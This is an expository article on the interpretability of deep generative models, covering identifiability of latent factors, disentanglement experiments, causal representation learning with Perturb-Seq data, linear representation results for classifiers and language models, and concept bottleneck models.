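# Interpretability of deep generative models and the role of post-hoc explanation methods

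## What deep generative models are and what there is to explain

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs, sentences or measurements of cells, to produce new examples that resemble them. Image generators and chatbots are built on such models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes their common aim in terms of probability. The examples come from an unknown distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible image or sentence, and training adjusts the network's parameters until the distribution of its outputs is close to the unknown one. This aim doesn't include explanation, so a network can produce convincing faces while nobody, including the people who trained it, can say which of its internal quantities sets the age of a face or which photographs shaped the result. Interpretability researchers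 try to explain this, either by designing models whose inner variables have a stated meaning or by analysing ordinary models after training.

Many of these models share one general form:

$$x = f(z) + \varepsilon$$

The observed item $x$ is a long list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. The latent variable $z$ is a list of unobserved quantities, usually much shorter. The function $f$, in practice a neural network, turns $z$ into $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate the form with gene expression, the activity level of each gene in a cell. Suppose a laboratory measures 300 genes in each of 500 cells. Each cell then has an $x$ with 300 entries, but the genes do not vary independently. Stress raises the expression of one group of genes together, and cell division raises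 another. A few biological programmes could therefore account for most of the variation, with $z$ recording how strongly each programme runs in a given cell. Increasing one entry of $z$ changes the expression of the genes in that programme, and $f$ determines which genes respond and by how much. The noise covers measurement error and whatever the programmes leave out. Only the table of expression values is available for training, so both $z$ and $f$ must be inferred from it.

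### Four families of model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) follows this form directly. To generate, it draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve in each dimension, and passes it through a network, the decoder, that returns $x$. Training also needs the reverse route, from a known $x$ to the values of $z$ that could have produced it. Computing this route exactly would mean integrating over every possible $z$, so a second network, the encoder, supplies an approximate distribution $q(z|x)$ instead. The two networks train together to maximise

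$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$ from $z$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and penalises codes that stray from the normal distribution $p(z)$ used for generation. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that in an ordinary autoencoder, nothing prevents the codes from forming isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and a random draw from one of these regions usually decodes to nothing meaningful. The VAE's latent variable is explicit, and the encoder estimates it for any input, but the decoder may not use it. Lai and colleagues show that if the decoder is powerful enough to model the data alone, training can settle on a solution that ignores $z$, so that changing $z$ has no effect on the output.

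*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced a different way of training. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise $z$ into a sample, and a discriminator receives real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better tell the two apart and updating the generator to make its samples harder to distinguish from real ones. The paper proves that, with unlimited capacity and an optimal discriminator, the generator does best exactly when its distribution equals that of the data, at which point the discriminator outputs one half for every sample. The noise vector is a latent variable that determines the whole image, and it usually has around 512 dimensions, according to *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024). The original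 GAN has no way to recover $z$ from an image, which makes a particular photograph harder to explain.

Diffusion models generate by removing noise. A fixed procedure first mixes random noise into each training image $x_0$ over many steps, so that after $i$ steps

$$x_i = \bar{\alpha}_i x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_i$ shrinks towards zero and the image fades into pure noise. The network receives $x_i$ and the step number, and training adjusts it to predict $\varepsilon$. To generate, the model starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, adds back a little fresh noise in the standard version, and repeats. Lai and colleagues treat this as a relative of the VAE in which the noising procedure takes the place of the encoder and only the decoder learns.

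The definition of a diffusion model's latent variable is less settled. One candidate is the sequence of noisy images, which gives a separate latent space for every step. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists others: the numerical representation of the user's prompt, the compressed image on which many systems run the diffusion (64×64×4 numbers in place of a 256×256 colour picture), and the "h-space" (the activations at the narrowest layer of the denoising network). According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), the h-space activations from all steps together determine most of the high-level content of an image but do not completely specify it. Anyone who explains a diffusion model in terms of its "latent space" therefore has to say which one they mean.

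An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It rests on the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the network runs again. Training maximises the probability that the network assigns to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. There is no initial draw of $z$. The nearest equivalent is the network's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes. These may well carry something like the topic or tone of a passage, but the preceding text and the network's weights determine them completely, so they are not an independent source of the text. Moran and Aragam's examples of models with the explicit form $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$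 are autoencoders, diffusions and flows (networks that transform noise into data by invertible steps), not language models.

### Three things an explanation can be about

Goodfellow and colleagues' network could generate an image of a handwritten 7 after training on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. Someone looking at that image might ask where it comes from.

If the question is about the trained model, the explanation is the computation that produced the image. The model's weights turned a particular draw of $z$ into this pattern of pixels, and they would have turned a nearby draw into a slightly different one. Goodfellow and colleagues moved $z$ in a straight line between two points and printed the digits generated along the way, which shows how the output varies with $z$ without reference to any individual scan.

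Another way to explain this 7 is to identify the scanned digits in the training data that it depends on, meaning that the model would have produced something else without them. Goodfellow and colleagues printed generated samples beside the nearest training example to show that the network had not memorised its data. This comparison finds the most similar training example but does not show whether that example influenced the output. Estimating that influence is a separate task, called training data attribution.

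The data-generating process lies outside the computer. People learned conventions for writing sevens, some of which include a bar across the stem, and a pen, a scanner and a cropping routine turned their handwriting into records. The process explains those records and what sevens generally look like, but nobody wrote this particular 7, so the process affects the generated image only through the records. A researcher who claims that one entry of $z$ *is* the slant of the writer's hand needs separate evidence that the two correspond.

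These answers are easy to confuse, and confusing them has worse consequences in science than with digits. Suppose that the laboratory in the gene-expression example handled its stressed cells on a different day from the rest, and that this affected the measurements, which statisticians call a batch effect. A model could represent this effect with a latent variable. An analyst who reported that variable would describe the model correctly, but a biologist who took it for a stress programme would be wrong about the cell. Even in the founding paper on GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues loosely summarise their theorem as the model "perfectly replicating the data generating process", when they proved that two distributions coincide.

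### Generation and understanding

Moran and Aragam separate two goals for a generative model. For *generation*, the model should match the distribution of the data. Researchers score it by a distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ignore the latent variables. For *understanding*, the model should recover the parameters behind the data: the value of $z$ for each observation, the function $f$, and the relations among the latent variables. They observe that most of the literature on generative AI is concerned only with generation.

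Success at generation does not carry over to understanding, because quite different parameters can produce the same distribution. A toy version of the gene example makes this concrete. Let there be two programmes, growth $g$ and stress $s$, independent of each other and each with a standard normal distribution. Gene A responds only to growth and gene B only to stress. Now define two new variables,

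$$u = \frac{g+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are also independent and standard normal, and they determine $g$ and $s$ exactly. A second model could therefore use $u$ and $v$ as its latent variables, with each gene responding to both, and generate expression tables with the same distribution as the first. The two models would score the same on any measure of generation quality, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Yet only the first has latent variables that match the biology. Statisticians say that the parameters are not identifiable. The VAE whose decoder ignores $z$ is a more extreme case, because it can generate excellent samples even though its latent variable carries no information about them.

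*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) warns that retraining a non-identifiable model after a small change to the data or settings may produce a very different model. An explanation of the original model may therefore not apply to the retrained one.

### Interventions, causal models and faithfulness

Some claims about latent variables concern what would happen if one of them changed. To test such a claim, a researcher performs an *intervention* by setting a variable to a chosen value, then observes what changes downstream. A *structural causal model* predicts these changes. It has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. In the model, an intervention replaces the chosen variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

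The following version adapts an example from Moran and Aragam, with invented biological labels. Let $z_1$ be a cell's stress, $z_2$ the activity of a repair programme and $z_3$ its growth:

$$z_1 = \nu_1, \qquad z_2 = 2z_1 + \nu_2, \qquad z_3 = -3z_1 + 3z_2 + \nu_3$$

The noise terms $\nu$ are independent and standard normal. Stress switches on repair and directly suppresses growth, while repair promotes growth. Suppose an observer looks only at cells in which repair happens to be 2. High repair is a sign of stress, so these cells have an average stress of 0.8, above the overall mean of zero, and their average growth is $-3(0.8) + 3(2) = 3.6$. Now suppose an experimenter sets repair to 2 in every cell. The second equation becomes $z_2 = 2$, and repair no longer depends on stress. Average stress is therefore zero, and average growth is $-3(0) + 3(2) = 6$.

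The second case is written $P(z_3 \mid do(z_2 = 2))$ in causal notation. A generative model that matched the undisturbed cells perfectly would reproduce the figure of 3.6, but a user who mistook that figure for the effect of raising repair could not detect the error from the match. Biologists can sometimes test such effects by experiment. Perturb-Seq, one of Moran and Aragam's motivating cases, uses CRISPR gene editing to disable, weaken or activate chosen genes and then measures expression in individual cells.

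Researchers can intervene on a trained network far more easily than on a cell, because they can read and change every number inside it. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions*, adding a certain vector to a diffusion model's h-space activations while it generates a face adds a smile. Explaining this vector as the model's control for smiling implies that it will have the same effect on other faces. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation correctly predicts what happens under interventions on the model. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) points to attention patterns, the weights with which a language model combines information from different tokens. Several methods have treated these weights as a record of which words mattered, but they do not always reflect how a word affected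 the prediction. Faithfulness also concerns only the model, so a faithful explanation of the smile vector could still reveal nothing about the muscles of a face.

### Explanations built in or added afterwards

The smile vector is a *post-hoc* explanation because researchers computed it after training, which was not designed to produce it. An *inherently interpretable* model is trained so that specified explanations are part of its computation. For example, one could train a VAE on gene expression under a constraint that ties each gene to only a few latent variables, so that the list of genes attached to a variable describes connections the model uses. Another design forces the output through a layer of variables with human-readable names. In both cases, "inherently interpretable" applies only to the specified explanation, and the rest of the network may be as opaque as any other.

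Researchers disagree about whether explanations have to be built into a model. Moran and Aragam favour building them in. They grant that post-hoc tools have given insight into image and language models, but object that these tools may not reflect what the model computes. They also cite a proof that many of them do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Others think researchers can explain trained models well enough by analysing their parts. Manduchi and colleagues, who report this case without fully endorsing it, note that researchers have found parts of GANs and VAEs that encode shape, texture or pose, and have used such findings to control what the models generate. They add that a built-in constraint that misses part of the real process can keep a model from learning important patterns. Non-identifiability undermines inferences from a model's variables to the world,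 but it does not rule out explaining a given trained network, because the network's weights are fixed and researchers can test claims about them by intervention. Manduchi and colleagues think the methods for such tests are still inadequate, and that a "mechanism" found after training may be a convenient but incomplete story.

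## Recovering the factors behind the data

An analyst who wants to report a latent variable as a growth programme or a stress programme has to rule out the other variables that would have generated the same data. Statisticians knew this problem long before deep learning from *factor analysis*, the linear case of $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$:

$$x = Bz + \varepsilon$$

Each row of the matrix $B$ corresponds to an observed feature, such as a gene, and each column to a latent factor. The entries, called loadings, measure how strongly each factor affects each feature. Researchers use the loadings to interpret the factors. If the genes with large loadings on a factor all take part in cell division, researchers interpret that factor as cell division.

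### Rotated factors

In the toy example, gene A responds only to growth $g$ and gene B only to stress $s$. We now add a gene C that responds equally to both, so the loadings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Ignoring measurement noise, genes A and B each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, while gene C has variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with each of the others. Because all the variables are normal with mean zero, we could learn nothing beyond these variances and covariances, even from an unlimited number of cells.

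Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives

$$u = \frac{g+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the loadings change as follows.

| Gene | Loadings on $g$ and $s$ | Loadings on $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

The right-hand column reproduces every variance and covariance. Gene C still has variance 1.41² = 2, and genes A and B are still uncorrelated because 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. But the biological interpretation is different. With $g$ and $s$, genes A and B are clean markers of two programmes, and gene C lies where they overlap. With $u$ and $v$, gene C is the clean marker, and $v$ is a switch that raises gene B while lowering gene A. If the first account were true, someone who wanted to lower gene C without disturbing gene A would suppress stress. If the second were true, they would have to lower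 $u$ and adjust $v$ to compensate. Any other angle of rotation gives another account that fits equally well.

The rotation leaves the distribution unchanged because two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, and turning it into a diamond makes the coordinates dependent. In linear models, non-Gaussian factors solve the problem. Moran and Aragam cite the classical result of *independent component analysis* (ICA) that if $x = Bz$ and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine $B$ up to the order and scale of the factors. The result fails if two or more factors are Gaussian.

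### Nonlinear models

A neural network in place of $B$ removes this protection. For any invertible function $m$ on the latent space,

$$x = f(z) + \varepsilon = f\big(m^{-1}(m(z))\big) + \varepsilon$$

so $m(z)$ can serve as the latent variable if $f \circ m^{-1}$ serves as the decoder. Uniform factors no longer help. One can stretch each uniform variable into a normal one, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into uniform variables. The new pair again fills the square and is again independent, yet each new variable depends on both old ones.

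How much freedom remains depends on the analyst's assumptions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of permitted decoders and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of permitted latent distributions. Moran and Aragam define an *indeterminacy transformation* as a function $m$ for which $f \circ m^{-1}$ still belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ and the distribution of $m(z)$ still belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. These functions form the *indeterminacy set*. For a linear model with standard normal factors, the set contains every rotation. If it contains only the identity function, the data determine the latent variables uniquely. Researchers usually settle for *disentanglement*, in which the set contains only reorderings of the variables and invertible changes to each variable separately. A disentangled model may represent growth as its third variable and on an odd scale, but it does not combine growth and stress in one variable.

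It is easy to shrink the set by assuming enough, but hard to find assumptions that do this and could also be true of cells or photographs.

### Disentanglement without labels

For some years researchers hoped that a suitable training objective would make such assumptions unnecessary. The best-known attempt, the β-VAE, puts a weight on the second term of the VAE objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

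With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β limits how much information about $x$ the code can carry and pulls the codes harder towards a distribution whose dimensions are independent. Researchers hoped that the model would then use one dimension for each real factor of variation, such as an object's size or position, because this would be the most efficient code. Later variants penalised statistical dependence among the dimensions more directly.

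Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, the factors behind the data cannot be recovered from the data alone. For any latent distribution with at least two independent dimensions, there are infinitely many invertible functions that leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. A model with these entangled variables can generate the same data as a model with the original ones. A method that receives only the data cannot distinguish between the two models, so whatever representation it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of them. Real data may still have special structure, and a network may happen to favour solutions that match it, but whether this happens reliably is an empirical question.

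Locatello and colleagues therefore used six methods, including the β-VAE, to train models on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. Four were existing datasets, such as dSprites, which consists of simple white shapes varying in form, size, rotation and position. The other three added colour, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* to dSprites. On each dataset, the researchers ran each method at six regularisation strengths (β in the β-VAE) and, for each strength, with 50 random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of training. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten latent dimensions, which they scored with six published measures of disentanglement.

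The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A poor setting with a good seed often beat a better setting. Users cannot identify the good runs by their scores, because computing the scores requires the true factors, which users are trying to find. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict disentanglement. Settings chosen on one dataset and used on another at least matched a random choice in only 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement also changed.

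Locatello and colleagues also looked for a practical benefit but did not find that models with higher scores reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this because few of their models were well disentangled. The scores are another weakness, since *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled. The experiments used small networks and toy images, and more recent architectures might vary less from seed to seed, although the theorem does not depend on the architecture.

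### Assumptions that identify the factors

Since then, research has focused on stating assumptions and proving what follows from them. One family of assumptions restricts how factors connect to features. Moran and Aragam call a feature an *anchor* if it depends on a single factor. In linear models, two anchors per factor are enough to identify the factors, given some further conditions. Suppose a second gene responds only to growth, as gene A does, and another responds only to stress, as gene B does, so that growth and stress have two anchors each. After the rotation, $u$ has only one anchor, gene C, and $v$ has none, so the two-anchor requirement excludes the rotated account. The analyst doesn't need to know the anchors in advance, because genes that share an anchor's factor show a recognisable pattern of covariance.

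The sparse VAE, which Moran and others proposed in 2022, extends this to neural networks. Every feature $j$ has a mask $w_j$ of zeros and ones that determines which latent variables can affect it:

$$x_j = f(w_j \odot z) + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With anchors and some conditions on $f$ and on the covariance of the factors, the latent variables are identifiable up to order and changes of scale. The assumption about the world is that every factor has some effects of its own. This is at least plausible for genes. It is hard to believe of pixels, since almost any pixel of a photograph changes with the position of the object, its size and the lighting.

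Another approach uses an *auxiliary variable* recorded with each observation, such as the time of measurement or the type of tissue. The identifiable VAE (iVAE), which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, requires the factors to be independent once this variable is known, and their distribution to change with it in a sufficiently rich way. In the toy example, suppose that growth and stress both have variance 1 in one tissue, but stress has variance 4 in a second. The rotated variables $u$ and $v$ are independent in the first tissue, but their covariance in the second is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they cannot be the factors in a model that requires independence in both tissues.

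The iVAE also assumes that the auxiliary variable affects the data only through the factors, so the decoder is the same for every value of that variable. This assumption would fail if the second set of cells were measured on a different machine that distorted the measurements. The batch effects described earlier are a common reason biological datasets differ, so a difference between datasets is not enough by itself to identify the factors.

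A *mixture prior* removes the need for an auxiliary variable. The 2022 paper that warned about retraining non-identifiable models assumes that the latent variables come from several distinct Gaussian clusters. The cluster each observation belongs to can remain unknown, because the clusters affect the distribution of the data. According to Moran and Aragam, the paper proves that this identifies the decoder up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift), provided that $f$ is piecewise affine, as many common networks are, and maps different latent values to different outputs. If the clusters are distinct enough, each factor is identifiable up to order, scale and shift. The assumption suits tissue with separate cell types better than cells that develop gradually from one state into another.

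### Interventions on latent variables

These assumptions can make the factors recoverable, but they don't determine the causal relations among them. If stress and repair are correlated, their joint distribution can be written as the distribution of stress times that of repair given stress, or as the distribution of repair times that of stress given repair, so observation alone cannot determine the causal direction. Moran and Aragam cite a proof by Squires and colleagues (2023) that, even with a linear decoder, recovering the full causal graph requires at least one intervention on every latent variable.

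A small calculation shows how interventions help. From the causal model of the previous section take only stress, $z_1 = \nu_1$, and repair, $z_2 = 2z_1 + \nu_2$. The inverse of their covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An experiment that halves the variance of stress turns the 5 into a 6 and changes nothing else. An experiment that cuts repair loose from stress, so that $z_2 = \nu_2$, turns the matrix into

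$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change in the first case has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, while the change in the second has rank two. A linear decoder mixes the entries of these matrices but preserves the rank of the difference. An analyst who sees only genes can therefore tell that the first experiment acted on a variable with no causes among the other latent variables. Squires and colleagues repeat this step to work out the order of the variables and then the arrows between them. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) extended the result to nonlinear decoders, assuming Gaussian latent variables with linear causal relations.

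Both results require that each experiment act on exactly one latent variable, that some experiment target every latent variable, and that the intervention disconnect the target from all its usual causes. Gene editing does not guarantee any of this. A CRISPR edit targets one gene, but that gene may belong to several programmes, and raising a programme's activity does not necessarily disconnect it from whatever normally controls it.

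### The CausalDiscrepancy VAE

Zhang and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that interventions remove the target's causes. Their model, the CausalDiscrepancy VAE, allows *soft* interventions, which push a variable up or down while its causes continue to act. Soft interventions alone show only which variables lie upstream of which others and can't distinguish direct from indirect effects, so Zhang and colleagues also assume that the causal graph is sparse. They applied the model to Perturb-Seq data that Norman and colleagues published in 2019. The data contain unperturbed cells and a separate set of cells for each of many experiments, each of which used CRISPR to activate a single gene.

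Moran and Aragam write the model as

$$\nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad z = (I - A)^{-1}\nu, \qquad x = f(z) + \varepsilon$$

The matrix $A$ holds the causal coefficients, such as the 2, −3 and 3 in the example of stress, repair and growth. The middle equation is the solution of the causal equations for $z$. During training, the model learns $A$, the decoder $f$ and an encoder that estimates the noise terms $\nu$ from a cell's expression profile. The model then computes $z$ from $\nu$.

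The model also learns a map $T$, which takes the label of an experiment and returns the latent variable that the experiment shifts and the size of the shift. Suppose that for an experiment that activates some gene, $T$ returns repair and 1.5. To simulate the experiment, the model takes noise values, adds 1.5 to the equation for repair, and solves the equations again. Stress stays the same, repair rises by 1.5, and growth rises by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The decoder turns the result into the expression profiles of virtual perturbed cells.

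Training maximises

$$\sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_{q(\nu_i|x_i)}[\log p(x_i|z_i)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\nu_i|x_i)\,\|\,p(\nu_i)\big)\Big) - \sum_e \mathrm{MMD}\big(\tilde{X}^{(e)}, X^{(e)}\big) - \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The first sum is the usual VAE objective, with $\nu$ in place of $z$. The second uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) to compare the virtual cells $\tilde{X}^{(e)}$ for each experiment $e$ with the real cells $X^{(e)}$. The MMD measures how far apart two collections of samples are by comparing similarities within each collection with similarities between them. A comparison between collections is necessary because sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. The last term sums the absolute values of the causal coefficients, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

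On the Perturb-Seq data, the method produces groups of genes and a causal graph over the groups. If $T$ sends the activations of several genes to the same latent variable, a biologist can interpret the variable by looking up what these genes have in common. Moran and Aragam give no figure for how well the groups agree with known biology. The groups call for some caution in any case, because $T$ by design assigns each experiment to one latent variable, so a gene that acts on two programmes would still end up in a single group. The theorem also describes only the best possible solution with unlimited data. Moran and Aragam note that the optimisation is difficult and sensitive to modelling assumptions, and that there is no settled way to evaluate a causal model of latent variables when the truth is unknown.

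### Classifiers and language models

The methods so far change the model to make its variables identifiable. More surprising results concern ordinary networks that were not designed for this. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers, which assign inputs to classes and are not generative models. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network assigns high probability to the correct class. Language models train with the same loss, with the next token as the class.

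Reizinger and colleagues assume that the latent variables $z$ of an image lie on a sphere and that each class $c$ has a centre $v_c$ there. The images of a class scatter around its centre in a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a normal distribution wrapped onto the sphere, with concentration κ. An unknown function turns $z$ into the image without losing information. If the classes are equally common, the true probability of a class is proportional to $e^{\kappa\langle v_c, z\rangle}$, where the angle brackets denote the scalar product. A classifier computes a representation $h(x)$ and assigns each class a probability proportional to $e^{\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle}$, where $w_c$ holds the weights of its last layer for that class. At the lowest possible loss the two sets of probabilities agree, so for any two classes

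$$\langle w_c - w_{c'}, h(x)\rangle = \kappa\,\langle v_c - v_{c'}, z\rangle$$

Both sides of these equations are linear, so with enough classes whose centres point in different directions, we can solve them for $h(x)$ as a linear function of $z$. The network has therefore undone the process that produced the images, up to a linear map.

In simulations that matched the theorem's assumptions, with five latent dimensions and 100 classes, a linear readout of $h(x)$ recovered 99.8% of the variance in the true latent variables. The figure fell to 82.1% with 20 dimensions and to 65.5% when the classes were very tightly concentrated, so recovery can be poor even when the assumptions hold. On benchmark images, networks trained only to classify objects also carried information about other factors. In Shapes3D, a collection of rendered scenes, linear predictions of object size had a correlation of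 0.21 with the true size when made from raw pixels and 0.99 when made from the network's representation. For vertical position in photographs of a real robot arm, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.71. The researchers left out periodic factors such as orientation, which do not fit the theory because a full turn returns to the starting point. They also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that a linear readout predicted most of the properties marked by human annotators better than chance. They concede that these properties are probably not the true latent variables.

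Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, carried the idea over to language models. In their model of how text arises, unobserved discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$. Let $c_1, c_2, \dots$ be all possible combinations of concept values. Their theorem states that the representation from which a language model predicts the next token is approximately

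$$h(x) \approx M\,[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

with a fixed matrix $M$ and vector $b$. If there were three topics and two sentiments, the representation would be a linear function of six log-probabilities. This would help to explain why researchers can often read a concept from a language model's activations with a linear classifier, or change it by adding a vector.

The theorem assumes that training has reached the true distribution of the next token. The context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. There must also be one more token than the representation has dimensions, which means thousands for a large model, and the output weights of these tokens must point in sufficiently different directions. Switching between these tokens must hardly change the probabilities of the concepts, whether the token is considered alone or with the context. Liu and colleagues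 consider these conditions mild because each concept can produce many different tokens. The conditions are harder to accept for words such as "goalkeeper" or "senate", which strongly indicate a topic. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem in simulations and for the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families.

Neither theorem guarantees disentanglement. A linear map can rotate the factors, so $h(x)$ may be related to the true factors exactly as $(u, v)$ is to $(g, s)$ in the toy example. No single coordinate of the representation need correspond to a factor, though a researcher who already has labels for stress can find the direction that represents it. The language-model result is also limited because $M$ need not be invertible. Twenty two-valued concepts have over a million combinations, and mapping a million numbers to a representation with a few thousand dimensions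 generally loses information.

### Whether people can use the factors

Even if all the assumptions hold and a model recovers the true factors, those factors might not mean anything to people. Moran and Aragam point out that principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data, usually returns well-defined factors that often have no clear interpretation. They add that even a familiar concept such as "size" can refer to physical size, file size or population size, and that no theorem determines which one a user needs.

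Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, measured how well people can work with latent variables. They gave participants an image from a generative model, a target image from the same model, and one slider for each latent dimension. Participants moved the sliders until the two images matched, which for the simpler datasets meant agreement of at least 90%. They could skip a problem after about 30 seconds. The reasoning was that someone who understands what the sliders do will move the right ones in the right direction.

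The first experiment had 90 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It used dSprites and a set of curves that each combined a sine wave with a straight line. On both datasets, Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a model built from the true factors. Thirty participants did the slider task, 15 on each dataset, and each worked with all three models.

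| Model | Problems solved, dSprites | Problems solved, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 15% | 34% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% |

The order matches a standard disentanglement score, which was lowest for the autoencoders and perfect for the true factors. The other 60 participants took a more conventional test, in which they saw examples and guessed whether one dimension had a low, medium or high value. This test did not separate the models, and in one version on the curves, participants answered 81% correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Participants who thought aloud during the test said they compared pictures without trying to understand the dimensions, so an explanation can pass this kind of test without users understanding it.

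Disentangled factors were clearly easier to use, although participants failed to solve a quarter of the dSprites problems even with perfectly disentangled ones. People had designed these datasets from factors that anyone would recognise, such as size and position, so the experiment does not show whether the true factors of a cell would be as easy to understand.

Ross and colleagues also tested handwritten digits from MNIST, where nobody knows the true factors. They assigned 15 participants to each of seven models. With five continuous dimensions, participants solved 38% of the problems with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE and 62% with a β-TCVAE, a variant that penalises dependence among dimensions. They did best, at 73%, with a β-TCVAE that had also received the digit labels during training and had a separate control for the digit. The gap between this model and the autoencoder may be understated,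 because Ross and colleagues excluded participants who solved no problems. They retained only 42% of participants for a ten-dimensional autoencoder, the lowest share for any model, against 88% for a ten-dimensional version of the labelled model. However, the difference in problems solved (p = 0.0006) narrowly misses the strict significance threshold for their 435 statistical tests. The difference in a second measure, the error that remained while participants worked, meets that threshold.

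In a smaller study, ten students thought aloud and wrote names beside the sliders. Those who had the five-dimensional labelled model called its digit control "number", "digit" or "class". They agreed less about the continuous dimensions, one of which they called "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". With the autoencoder, most gave up on naming and moved one slider after another while watching the match percentage. All ten found the labelled model easier to understand than the autoencoder, largely because it let them choose the digit, the one factor the researchers had named before training.

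## Generative models that compute through named concepts

Developers can name many more factors before training than the single digit control in the study by Ross and colleagues. They choose a vocabulary of concepts, label the training data with it, and make the model's output depend on variables that match the labels.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) is an influential argument for building interpretability into models. It argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced the model's computation exactly would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and a judge or doctor who relies on it cannot tell which. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate.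 Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) later found that many different models often perform about equally well on the same problem, so one of them may be interpretable.

Rudin recommends models that a person can read in advance, such as short lists of rules. The position paper *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) describes them as interpretable before inference, because their readable structure fully determines what they do with every input. Nobody can read the eight billion weights of a language model in this way. Concept models make only one stage of the computation readable.

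### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck* for classifiers in 2020. One network turns the input $x$ into a list of concept activations $c$, and a second function computes the answer $y$ from $c$ alone:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

Suppose a bird classifier has a concept "hooked beak" with an activation between 0 and 1, and computes each species' score as a weighted sum of concept activations. An activation of 0.9 with a weight of 2 adds 1.8 to the score for "hawk". A user who sees that the beak is straight can set the activation to 0, which removes the 1.8. Training needs pictures labelled with concepts as well as species, and uses one loss for the concepts and another for the species.

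A classifier can discard everything that doesn't affect the answer. A generator has to produce the whole picture, including the branch, the sky and the lighting, and no list of named concepts covers all of that. The *concept bottleneck generative model* of Ismail and colleagues (2024) therefore adds an unlabelled channel $u$:

$$x \rightarrow (c, u) \rightarrow y$$

This channel carries whatever the named concepts miss. It could also duplicate them, and the model could then ignore $c$, much as a powerful VAE decoder can ignore its latent variable. An extra loss discourages this by pushing the two channels' representations to be orthogonal, so that they encode different information.

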